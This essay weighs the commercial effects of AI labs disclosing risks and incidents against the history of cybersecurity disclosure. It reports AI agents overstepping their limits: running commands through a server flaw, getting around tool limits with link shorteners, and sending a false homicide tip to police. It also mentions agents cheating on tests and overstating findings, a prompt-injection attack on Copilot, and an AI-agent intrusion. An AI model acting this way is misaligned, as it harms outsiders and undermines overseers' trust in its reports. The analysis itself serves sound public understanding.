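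Gioino accepts that engineers, investors and business buyers see Anthropic's warnings as a sign of diligence. Her concern is the general public, who in her view remember only that AI is dangerous and don't distinguish the company that raised the subject from the others. If she is right, safety talk might still pay for Anthropic while hurting its competitors. Suppose it shrinks the AI market from $100 billion to $90 billion but raises Anthropic's share from 20% to 25%. Anthropic's sales would rise from $20 billion to $22.5 billion, and everyone else's would fall from $80 billion to $67.5 billion. (These numbers are invented.)

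Dario Amodei gave a different explanation for the distrust in a post on X. According to Gioino, he attributed the public's negative view of AI to the industry's failure so far to deliver enough of the benefits it had promised, such as cures for diseases, and not to what he or other chief executives had said about risk. He also noted that he had written one major essay about AI's benefits and one about its risks.

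Neither of them has evidence about cause and effect. Gioino cites the Gallup, Pew and Quinnipiac surveys, but none of these included a question about whether people had heard Amodei's warnings or seen the advertisement. Many Americans object to AI for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. In the Quinnipiac poll, 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community, most often because of electricity costs. Amodei has also warned about job losses, so he may have contributed to that fear, but people can also develop it from what they see at work.

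International surveys don't settle the argument either. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) found that trust in ChatGPT and Gemini had risen in nearly every country it tracked, and that distrust was concentrated in rich English-speaking countries. Gillespie and colleagues had similarly found that 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones. People who read English-language news probably hear more of the labs' warnings, which fits Gioino's theory. But they also differ from other people in how they expect AI to affect their jobs and how much they trust large companies.

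Amodei's explanation doesn't fit young adults well. Americans under 50 are twice as likely as older people to use ChatGPT (57% compared with 28%), so they have probably seen more of its benefits. Yet Pew found that adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society, and in Gallup's survey the share of them who trusted businesses to use it responsibly fell from 30% to 20% in a year. Amodei could reply, perhaps correctly, that help with an essay is a small benefit compared with a cure for cancer, but then his explanation can't be tested until AI has produced such cures.

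The airline comparison is also a weaker argument for secrecy than it first appears. Pan Am promised security that it then failed to provide, rather than admitting a weakness, so its experience could equally be a warning against boasting. Airlines can leave safety out of their advertisements because governments license their aircraft and publish detailed investigations of their accidents, so passengers don't have to rely on the airline's word. An AI company could follow their example by dropping the tombstones from its commercials and publishing its error rates and incident reports elsewhere.

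### The false tip to Philadelphia police

Anthropic published such an incident report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, on October 9, 2026. It describes cases in which Claude took actions on real websites that it should not have taken. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data that required a fee or access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tools. Anthropic wrote that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the break-ins it had disclosed during the summer.

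One case attracted most of the attention. On July 18 Anthropic asked a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story. One page belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the public can send information about killings to the Philadelphia police. The model filled in the form, writing "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," as quoted in Stan's *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (2026). The website marked the message as spam, and it never reached an investigator.

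Police objected to the incident even though it had done no practical damage. They said their spam filter didn't make it less serious for an AI system to pose as a person with knowledge of a homicide, and they reminded Anthropic that the cases involved "real victims, grieving families and investigators". They were objecting to what the model did, and would have done so even if a journalist had discovered it.

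They also complained about the delay, calling it "unacceptable" that Anthropic had taken two months to detect and report the false tip. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later, on October 7. Even if Anthropic had told them the day it found out, the delay would still have been more than two months. Better monitoring would have done much more to avoid this criticism than faster reporting, although nine days is also a long time to wait before telling police about false evidence.

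The response to the admission came largely from Washington and the press. According to Stan, Anthropic had briefed the White House and notified the agencies whose websites were involved, and the government then instructed AI companies to report such incidents. Anthropic's competitors now had to report them too, which reduces the disadvantage of being the first to disclose. However, the FTC demanded documents only five days after the report, which may have discouraged other companies from coming forward.

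Journalists used stronger words than Anthropic had, and a company that discloses an incident in careful language can't expect the press to keep that language. The title of Anthropic's disclosure referred to "unintended model actions". Moon (2026) ran under the headline *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*, and Landymore (2026) led with the anger in Philadelphia in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*. Neither headline was unreasonable, since running commands on somebody else's server through a software flaw is a kind of break-in.

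Anthropic also lost control of the timing. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) shows that the police wrote their statement before the report appeared. A company should warn the people it has affected before it publishes, but this gives them the chance to tell the story first, so the company may lose the benefit of "stealing thunder".

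Nobody quoted in this coverage criticised Anthropic for disclosing the tip. The police wished they had heard about it sooner, but they didn't know about the message until Anthropic told them, and they might never have noticed one anonymous entry among their spam. Anthropic could probably have avoided the episode by keeping quiet, so fear of exposure doesn't explain its candour well. The prospectus it was about to publish may explain it better.

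The published reactions came from police, officials and journalists. Customers who use Claude to write software or answer emails may have read the same stories without concern, or they may have delayed giving an agent access to their own websites, but news outlets would not report either response.

### What Anthropic's revenue can show

Anthropic's sales are the most obvious evidence that candour doesn't drive customers away. It took in about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, while its leaders were warning of catastrophe. It first disclosed its models' break-ins on July 30, early in that quarter, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). It published more about them on September 9. Revenue could hardly have grown twelvefold if disclosures like these had caused customers to leave in large numbers.

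That growth could easily hide smaller losses. If candour reduced Anthropic's sales by a tenth, they would otherwise have been about $18.9 billion, and nobody outside the company could detect the loss. The figures also end on September 30, so they don't include any reaction to the report on the Philadelphia tip.

The same accounts show that Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third. This is just as weak as evidence for the opposite conclusion, that the July and September disclosures drove customers away, because a company that has more than doubled its sales in three months will usually find it hard to do so again.

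Most of the growth is more likely due to model quality. Businesses pay for Claude mainly because it writes code and completes office work well, and they may tolerate a worrying incident report from the supplier of the best tool. Customers may be less forgiving of a vendor with an average product. The hypothetical startup, whose agent competes with dozens of similar ones, could lose a sale over an admission that Anthropic's customers would ignore.

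Customers also stay because switching takes work. A company that has built its software around one model has to rewrite instructions, repeat its tests and retrain staff before moving to another. In a 2025 Menlo Ventures survey of about 150 technical leaders, only 11% had changed suppliers in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same supplier. At that rate, fewer than 3% would switch in a typical quarter for any reason. Even customers who were upset by the July disclosure might not have left by the end of September.

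The most serious problem is the lack of a comparison group. To know how candour affected Anthropic's sales, one would need to compare it with a company that had the same models and prices but kept its incidents secret. OpenAI doesn't qualify, since it disclosed serious incidents of its own in the same months. Other developers say less about their failures, but they also differ from Anthropic in model quality, prices and customers.

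Anthropic's contract records could help show whether the October 9 report affected renewals. The date a business customer first signed mostly determined whether its contract came up for renewal in the weeks before the report or the weeks after. If the renewal rate fell after the report, and hadn't fallen at the same time in earlier years, the disclosure would be a plausible cause. The comparison would cover only a short period, because the prospectus, another large disclosure, followed on October 26.

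### Customers who left or stayed

Individual cases could show customers' reasons more directly, but companies seldom explain publicly why they changed or kept a supplier. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude because of the dispute over military uses, not because Anthropic had admitted a failure. The new users Claude gained during that dispute were also responding to Anthropic's refusal, and they may have admired it without knowing anything about Claude's error rate.

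Thomson Reuters reported that early users liked its AI-Assisted Research tool despite finding errors. This is some evidence that professionals accept an imperfect product if it saves them enough time. But Thomson Reuters chose which reactions to report, and people who volunteer to try a new product early are probably more patient than the average buyer.

The FTC's orders against Workado and Evolv offered better opportunities to observe how customers respond. Workado's letter and Evolv's offer to cancel contracts gave people who had already paid for a product bad news about it on a known date, and those people could then leave. The FTC announced the orders before customers had decided whether to leave, so its announcements don't include the number who did.

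Such a count would still need careful interpretation, because it would not show why customers left or stayed. A customer who cancels after one of these letters may be reacting to the flaw, or to having heard about it from a regulator instead of the company. A school may keep its scanners because it trusts them or because it has no money in the budget to replace them.

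## What cybersecurity marketing and disclosure show

Software companies have argued since the late 1980s about whether to admit security flaws, so researchers have had time to measure some of the results. Over that period, security companies frightened customers and promised them complete protection, while other software companies slowly got used to publishing their own mistakes.

### Fear and silver bullets

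The computer engineer Gene Amdahl popularised the phrase "fear, uncertainty and doubt", or FUD, in the 1970s, after leaving IBM to start a competing company. He used it to describe how IBM's salespeople made customers nervous about buying from anyone else. In security, FUD means selling a product by frightening the buyer. Vendors have to cause some fear, because people who don't expect attacks have no reason to buy a product that stops them.

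After raising fear, vendors often promise complete protection. In November 2001 Oracle began advertising its database software as "Unbreakable", with the line "Can't break it. Can't break in." By Oracle's count, attacks on its website rose from about 3,000 a week to 30,000. The British researcher David Litchfield soon reported a series of flaws in Oracle's products. Oracle then said the slogan referred to its commitment to security and to the independent evaluations its products had passed, much as LexisNexis later narrowed its promise of "hallucination-free" citations. TaoSecurity's *Deflect Silver Bullets* (2007) recalls that the chief executive of ISS, a security company, posed with a silver bullet in 2003 to announce a new product.

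In *The Market for Silver Bullets*, Grigg (2008) argues that such promises survive because neither buyers nor sellers know which security products work. In Akerlof's market for used cars, by contrast, the seller knows which cars are bad. A buyer can kick a gate to see if it holds, but testing a burglar alarm properly takes a burglar, and one burglar's failure is little evidence that the next will fail. Attackers also look for ways around whatever most people have bought.

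Grigg expresses the value of a security product as a formula. If an attack costs C and has probability p, and the product cuts the cost by a share S and the probability by a share s, then

value = Cp(S + s − sS)

Suppose an attack would cost a company $1 million and has a 5% chance of happening in a year. A product that cuts the cost by 20% and the chance by 40% is worth $26,000 a year. If a salesperson persuades the buyer that the chance is 50%, the same product seems worth $260,000. The salesperson can do this without lying, because neither of them knows the true chance.

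Buyers who can't do this calculation copy one another. Grigg expects them to settle on a common set of "best practices", which may do more to protect managers from blame than companies from attack. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) describes a later survey by the research firm Forrester, in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of incidents varied widely. This suggests that buyers don't know how well their controls work, but it can't show whether sellers know.

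Whether an AI company knows more than its audience depends on the risk. The hypothetical startup can measure how often its agent gets refunds wrong, so it knows more than the shop owner. But a lab and its audience are both guessing about how often a future model will contribute to a catastrophe, because nobody can measure that.

### How one answer becomes $10 billion

Estimates of the cost of cybercrime have given salespeople many frightening numbers. *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) listed figures from the previous two years that ranged from $560 million to $1 trillion. AT&T's chief security officer gave the larger figure in testimony to the US Senate. Some figures described victims' losses and others described criminals' revenue.

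Most estimates of cybercrime losses rest on surveys. If 1,000 people represent a population of 200 million, each dollar they report adds $200,000 to the national total, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion. Errors don't cancel out, because people can overstate a loss by any amount but can't report one below zero.

The FTC's 2006 survey of identity theft reached 4,917 people. Its researchers threw out two answers that looked wrong and would have added $37.3 billion to the $15.6 billion estimate of total losses. The agency's estimates for 2004 and 2008 were $47 billion and $54 billion, so either losses fell by two-thirds and then more than tripled, or the surveys were very unreliable.

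Rare crimes are especially hard to survey. If 1% of people have suffered a crime and another 1% make up stories, half of the reported cases are false, and a larger sample doesn't help because both groups grow with it. Florêncio and Herley recommend comparing the average loss with the median, which is the loss of the person in the middle. In a 2007 survey by the research firm Gartner, the average loss among phishing victims (people tricked into giving away passwords or card details) was $857 and the median was $200, so a few large claims produced most of the total.

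None of this shows that cybercrime losses are small or that vendors invented the figures, and the FTC had nothing to sell. But a vendor that can choose between estimates of $560 million and $1 trillion has an obvious reason to quote the larger one. Florêncio and Herley worked for Microsoft, which was a frequent target of criminals and might have preferred smaller estimates, but their arithmetic is correct regardless.

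### Victims who can't pay

Security companies also publish threat reports, which are free accounts of who attacked whom and how. *A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2021) describes these reports as mainly marketing. A vendor can't easily prove how well its product protects anyone, so it demonstrates its skill by analyzing an impressive attack, and then usually recommends its own products.

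Maschmeyer and colleagues expected security vendors to favour reporting on attacks with a new technique, an important victim and a notorious attacker. Attacks on activists, journalists and charities seldom meet these conditions. Attackers can use simple techniques against these groups, which can't afford expensive protection. To test this, the researchers collected 629 reports by security companies and 71 by independent research centres, all from 2009 to 2018.

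Only 82 of the companies' reports (13%) discussed a threat to civil society groups. Of these, 22 covered it as their main subject, 30 covered it as a secondary subject, and 30 mentioned it in passing. Just eight tracked the use of commercial spyware against particular targets. Yet Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found signs of such spyware in 12 countries in 2012 and in 51 by 2018. When the companies blamed a government for attacking civil society, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 of 40 cases. The independent centres also named Ethiopia, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and others.

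The 13% figure doesn't prove neglect by itself, because nobody knows the true share of attacks on civil society groups. The reports on APT28, a Russian military hacking group, are better evidence. Citizen Lab found that civil society made up 21% of the targets in one of the group's campaigns, and the security company SecureWorks found 36% in another. But only 15 of 57 company reports on APT28 mentioned civil society.

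Vendors might not see these attacks, since they mostly watch their paying customers' networks. At least one omission is hard to explain that way. A 2018 Trend Micro report on a different hacking group listed a web address beginning with "tibetnews" among its technical evidence, but never mentioned that the group might be attacking Tibetans.

Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't prove a commercial motive and that independent centres have their own bias towards civil society. Deibert, one of the co-authors, directs one such centre, Citizen Lab. Zeltser, a security executive quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, accepted in reply that there may be a gap, but said that a company may need to concentrate on its core mission and expertise and that publicly funded organisations should fill any gap that results.

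### How publishing flaws became normal

After a worm (a program that copies itself between computers) disrupted the early internet in 1988, the US government funded a centre called CERT at Carnegie Mellon University to handle security reports. CERT told vendors about flaws privately and generally waited for a fix before publicising them. Some vendors took months to fix a flaw, and others did nothing.

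From 1993, impatient researchers posted full details of software flaws on a mailing list called Bugtraq. Vendors complained that this gave criminals instructions. In October 2001, after several worms had spread through flaws in Microsoft's software, Scott Culp of Microsoft called the practice "information anarchy". Researchers answered that vendors fixed flaws only when someone embarrassed them.

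The compromise was to set a deadline for publication. CERT announced in 2000 that it would publish flaws after 45 days whether or not the vendor had fixed them, and Google's Project Zero team adopted a 90-day limit in 2014. In what is now called coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the vendor privately, the vendor prepares a fix, and both publish at about the same time.

Companies were slow to accept this. In 2005 Michael Lynn planned to show a conference how attackers could take over Cisco's routers. He was a researcher at ISS, whose chief executive had posed with the silver bullet. Cisco had already fixed the flaw Lynn used, but it still had workers cut his slides out of the conference books. Lynn resigned from ISS and gave the talk anyway, and both companies took him to court to try to stop him from describing the danger.

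Before 1999, two security products could list the same flaw under different names, so a customer couldn't tell whether one product detected more flaws or just counted differently. In 1999 MITRE, an American non-profit, launched CVE, a common list that gives each publicly known flaw its own number, which made flaws easier to discuss.

Microsoft changed its priorities in January 2002, when Bill Gates sent all employees a memo on what he called Trustworthy Computing. If they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, he wrote, "we need to choose security". The company stopped most development of Windows for about two months while thousands of staff took training and searched for flaws. Delaying its main product made this a more expensive commitment than a memo alone.

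Companies also began to pay outsiders for reports of security flaws. Netscape offered the first well-known bug bounty in 1995, Google and Microsoft followed in 2010 and 2013, and the US Defense Department joined in 2016. A company can also use a bounty to hide a breach. In 2016 hackers stole data on 57 million Uber users and drivers, and Uber paid them $100,000 through its bounty programme in return for a promise of secrecy. Uber told the public a year later, and in 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation.

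### Why the admission became cheap

By the mid-2000s most professional buyers knew that all large programs contain flaws, so a vendor that admitted to flaws didn't look worse than its rivals. The number of flaws a company found was also a poor measure of quality, because a company that searches harder finds more.

Outsiders would probably publish a flaw if the vendor didn't, so a vendor could influence when the flaw became public more easily than it could keep the flaw secret. Cooperating with whoever found the flaw gave the vendor time to prepare.

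The notice also usually came with a fix, which was useful to customers and made an admission of failure look like a service. In October 2003 Microsoft began releasing most of its fixes on one day each month so customers could plan for them. A routine like this also draws less attention to any single flaw.

However, a fix protects only customers who install it. The Slammer worm of January 2003 spread through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed six months earlier.

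### What researchers measured

Telang and Wattal's *Do Security Vulnerability Announcements Impact Software Vendors* compared newspaper and industry reports of software flaws with vendors' share prices. A vendor lost about 0.6% of its market value on average when someone reported a flaw. The 2007 journal version found larger losses when the vendor was small, the market was competitive, the flaw was severe, or the vendor had no patch ready. Because the sample included flaws that newspapers chose to report, the average probably overstates the cost of a routine flaw.

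*Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*, a summary on an MIT website, also reports that vendors did no better when they announced a flaw themselves than when a third party did. This differs from the experiments on "stealing thunder", in which people judged a company more kindly if it disclosed its own bad news. If a vendor's share price falls no further when someone else announces the flaw, a vendor that cares only about its share price has no reason to speak first. The need for a patch can give it a reason, since a vendor that works with the finder is more likely to have a patch ready when the flaw is announced.

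Publicly disclosing software flaws seems to speed up patches. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) found in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior* that disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to release a patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors fixed severe flaws faster than less severe ones, and responded more slowly to flaws that CERT hadn't handled.

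These results depend on statistical adjustment. Shape of Code (2016) plotted the same researchers' data, from 2001 to 2003, and found that the raw data didn't match the popular belief that publicity hurries vendors. But if finders keep the most dangerous flaws private, and vendors fix dangerous flaws first anyway, then in the raw data private reporting will seem to speed up fixes more than it does.

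Publishing a flaw can speed up the patch, but it also alerts attackers before customers can fix the problem. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models how long a vendor should have before the details are published. Without a deadline, the vendor typically takes longer than is best for society because its customers bear much of the harm, so a shorter deadline can help. The case for a short deadline is stronger if some users can protect themselves without a patch, for example by switching off the affected feature, although their precautions may leave other users more exposed.

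Disclosure also appears to help people whose data a company has lost. California began requiring companies to notify these people in 2003, and most other states followed at different times. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used these differences in timing to estimate the laws' effect on complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009. It found that they reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an estimated 6.1% on average. The reduction is modest, partly because a notice only helps someone who acts on it. The study couldn't separate the benefit of warning victims from that of pushing companies to improve their security.

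### The case against SolarWinds

In December 2020 SolarWinds, a Texas software company, learned that hackers had hidden malicious code in an update to its Orion product. Up to 18,000 customers, including US government agencies, had installed the update. The US government blamed Russian intelligence. SolarWinds had said in a statement on its website that it used strong passwords, controlled access carefully and followed other good practices.

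The SEC sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, in October 2023, alleging that they had misled investors. It quoted internal documents, including a 2018 presentation in which Brown described the company's critical assets as very vulnerable.

Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case in July 2024. He treated general praise of the company's security in press releases and blog posts as puffery. He also found that the risk factors in its securities filings, though general, had warned investors sufficiently. He let the fraud claims about the website statement continue because it described specific practices that the SEC said the company hadn't followed.

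The SEC dropped the case in November 2025 and can't bring it again, so no court decided whether the website statement was fraudulent. SolarWinds had separately paid $26 million in 2022 to settle with shareholders. A company lawyer could take the episode as one more reason to prefer vague claims to specific ones, and might also advise staff not to write down what worries them.

### AI failures without patches or numbers

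Some flaws in AI products fit well into cybersecurity's older disclosure system. In June 2025 researchers published EchoLeak, an attack in which hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data. Microsoft gave the flaw a CVE number and fixed it on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. The flaw was mostly in which data the software let the model access and send.

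A model's own tendencies are harder to fix than a software flaw. When OpenAI opened a bug bounty in 2023, it excluded hallucinations and other problems with what its models wrote because, it said, they were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". Developers have since paid for reports of some jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards), but a model can also give a customer a wrong answer about a refund without anyone attacking it.

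Kobie (2026) reported in *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* that Anthropic had tightened its security and adjusted its training after its models broke into other organisations' systems. Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to misalignment, so better security alone wasn't enough. Retraining may make such behaviour rarer without removing it, and customers can't easily check whether it is gone, because rare failures take thousands of tests to detect.

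Without a patch, a company's admissions no longer look like a service. Its market value may also fall further, if investors in AI companies react like those Telang and Wattal studied. Anthropic was valued at about $2 trillion on its stock-market debut, according to *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026), so a 0.6% fall would be a loss of $12 billion. That percentage comes from software vendors two decades ago, and shares often move by more than that on an ordinary day, but it suggests why a listed lab's lawyers would look closely at an incident report.

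AI also has no list of failures with CVE's reach and acceptance. Numbering AI failures would be difficult even if companies wanted to do it. Suppose one shop finds that the startup's agent misstates the refund deadline in 8% of conversations, and another shop, with a newer version and different documents, finds 3%. The shops may be seeing the same failure or two with different causes. In ordinary software, a programmer can often settle such a question by finding the faulty line of code.

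One advantage of error rates over lists of flaws is that buyers can compare them. Gray Swan's tests found rates of cheating from 0.8% to nearly 63%. Every developer has the flaw, but to different degrees, so admitting it could lose a poor developer many sales and a good one few.

The lack of a patch is also a weaker excuse for silence than it seems. Security researchers delay publication mainly because attackers could use the details. Disclosing that an agent handles refunds badly doesn't expose users to criminals, and a shop owner who knows about the problem can send those questions to a person. In the model in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*, earlier publication is better when users have a remedy of this kind. Publishing a jailbreak still helps attackers as well as warning users, and this problem may last longer than it does for ordinary software, since the developer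 can't promise a complete fix by the end of a 90-day deadline.

Another difference is that AI agents can harm outsiders. A customer who hears about a software flaw can at least update the software. The companies that Anthropic's models broke into were not testing Claude, and neither they nor Anthropic discovered the breaches until the week of the announcement, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Anthropic notified the companies but declined to name them publicly. Breach-notification laws are a closer precedent for these incidents than coordinated disclosure, because they require a company to tell the people it has harmed, even those who aren't its customers. But these laws generally apply only when personal data leaks, so they wouldn't cover every unwanted action by an agent.

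### Threat reports from AI labs

AI labs now publish threat reports describing how criminals and governments misused their models and how the labs responded. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out mainly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported in Fortune. The company attributed the attack to hackers backed by the Chinese state, who had used its coding tool against about 30 organisations. In May 2026 Google's researchers announced the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about) that they believed an AI model had written, according to Security Boulevard (2026).

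Both claims may be right, since they describe different achievements. Anthropic's report meets all the conditions that Maschmeyer and colleagues expected of a security vendor's report. The technique was new, the targets included large technology companies and government agencies, and the suspected attacker was one of America's main rivals. Using a chatbot to write better scam emails to pensioners meets none of these conditions. Like the security companies, Anthropic recommended its own product, arguing that the abilities the attackers had misused made Claude important for defence.

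The report differed from ordinary vendor marketing because the attackers had used Anthropic's own product. Anthropic admitted that Claude's safeguards had failed. It also disclosed that Claude had often overstated its findings and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, which slowed the attackers down. Security researchers criticised Anthropic for omitting technical details, such as the addresses the attackers used, that would have helped others check the account or look for the same intruders.

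Boasting that a product is dangerous can attract attackers, as Oracle's boast about safety did. Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview under Project Glasswing, but outsiders reportedly gained access through a contractor. Tim Mackey of the security company Black Duck told SiliconANGLE (2026) that Anthropic's marketing had been "effectively a challenge". Black Duck sells protection against software supply chain risks, so Mackey too had a commercial reason to stress this kind of weakness.

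Security companies have learned that Anthropic's name attracts attention. Roy Paz, who worked on a report about Anthropic, told Upstarts Media that "everyone wants this nugget of gold". In a separate case, Matthews reported in November 2026 that Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in software built on the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic introduced to connect AI assistants with other systems. The headline referred to "Anthropic tech", but the researchers hadn't reported any breach of Anthropic's own systems, and some of the software belonged to Amazon. Developers had released fixes for the five flaws that Alt Security had made public, but many of those it had reported privately still had no fix.

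### Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic

On October 26, 2026, the day Anthropic filed its prospectus, the Washington Post reported that the security startup Cathedral had entered Anthropic's internal systems. Four former members of Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) had founded Cathedral months earlier. It builds offensive and defensive AI tools for the US military and had raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation, according to Constantin (2026), in *Four former DOGE staffers raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation*.

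Cathedral wrote in a draft report that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's systems within 12 hours, through third-party software that Anthropic used for sales, personnel and administration. The agents reached data including salaries, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about advanced models, according to Chowdhary (2026) in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*. They were working under a programme that lets outside researchers test Anthropic's systems.

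Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but said it involved a "limited set" of systems. It said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, its source code or its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The intrusion exposed some business contacts and basic account records, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Post's story.

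Anthropic said Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to other suppliers' products. This is consistent with the "12 hours" if Cathedral started the clock when its agents changed targets. A customer who hears only about the 12 hours will think Anthropic's defences are weak, while one who hears only about the failed attempts may think they are strong.

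Each side also accused, or nearly accused, the other of poor disclosure. Cathedral presented its findings as a wake-up call for American companies. Anthropic replied that the startup had exaggerated the danger to national security, hadn't fully followed the programme's rules and hadn't disclosed everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral answered that it had kept its data access to a minimum. Neither has published the logs needed to settle these points.

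Cathedral sells security to companies and the government, so it had a clear commercial interest in alarming people. An unnamed Trump administration official pointed to a more frightening adversary, telling the Post that if such a young company could do this, "the Chinese aren't far behind" (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic had an equally clear reason to reassure people on the day it invited the public to buy its shares.

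Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, gave the best outside opinion after the Post asked him to review the draft. He judged that Cathedral had found significant problems. He said that many companies struggle to control the outside software connected to their systems, but that Anthropic could have done better. His assessment supports Cathedral's claim that the flaws were serious but does not endorse its larger claims about the nation's defences.

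The older practice of reporting flaws privately and fixing them still worked to some extent. Anthropic closed the access on the day Cathedral reported it, told federal officials, and switched off the affected software until the suppliers confirmed they had fixed it. But nobody has publicly named the suppliers or the flaws, so other companies that use the same products can't tell from the coverage whether an attacker had already gotten in.
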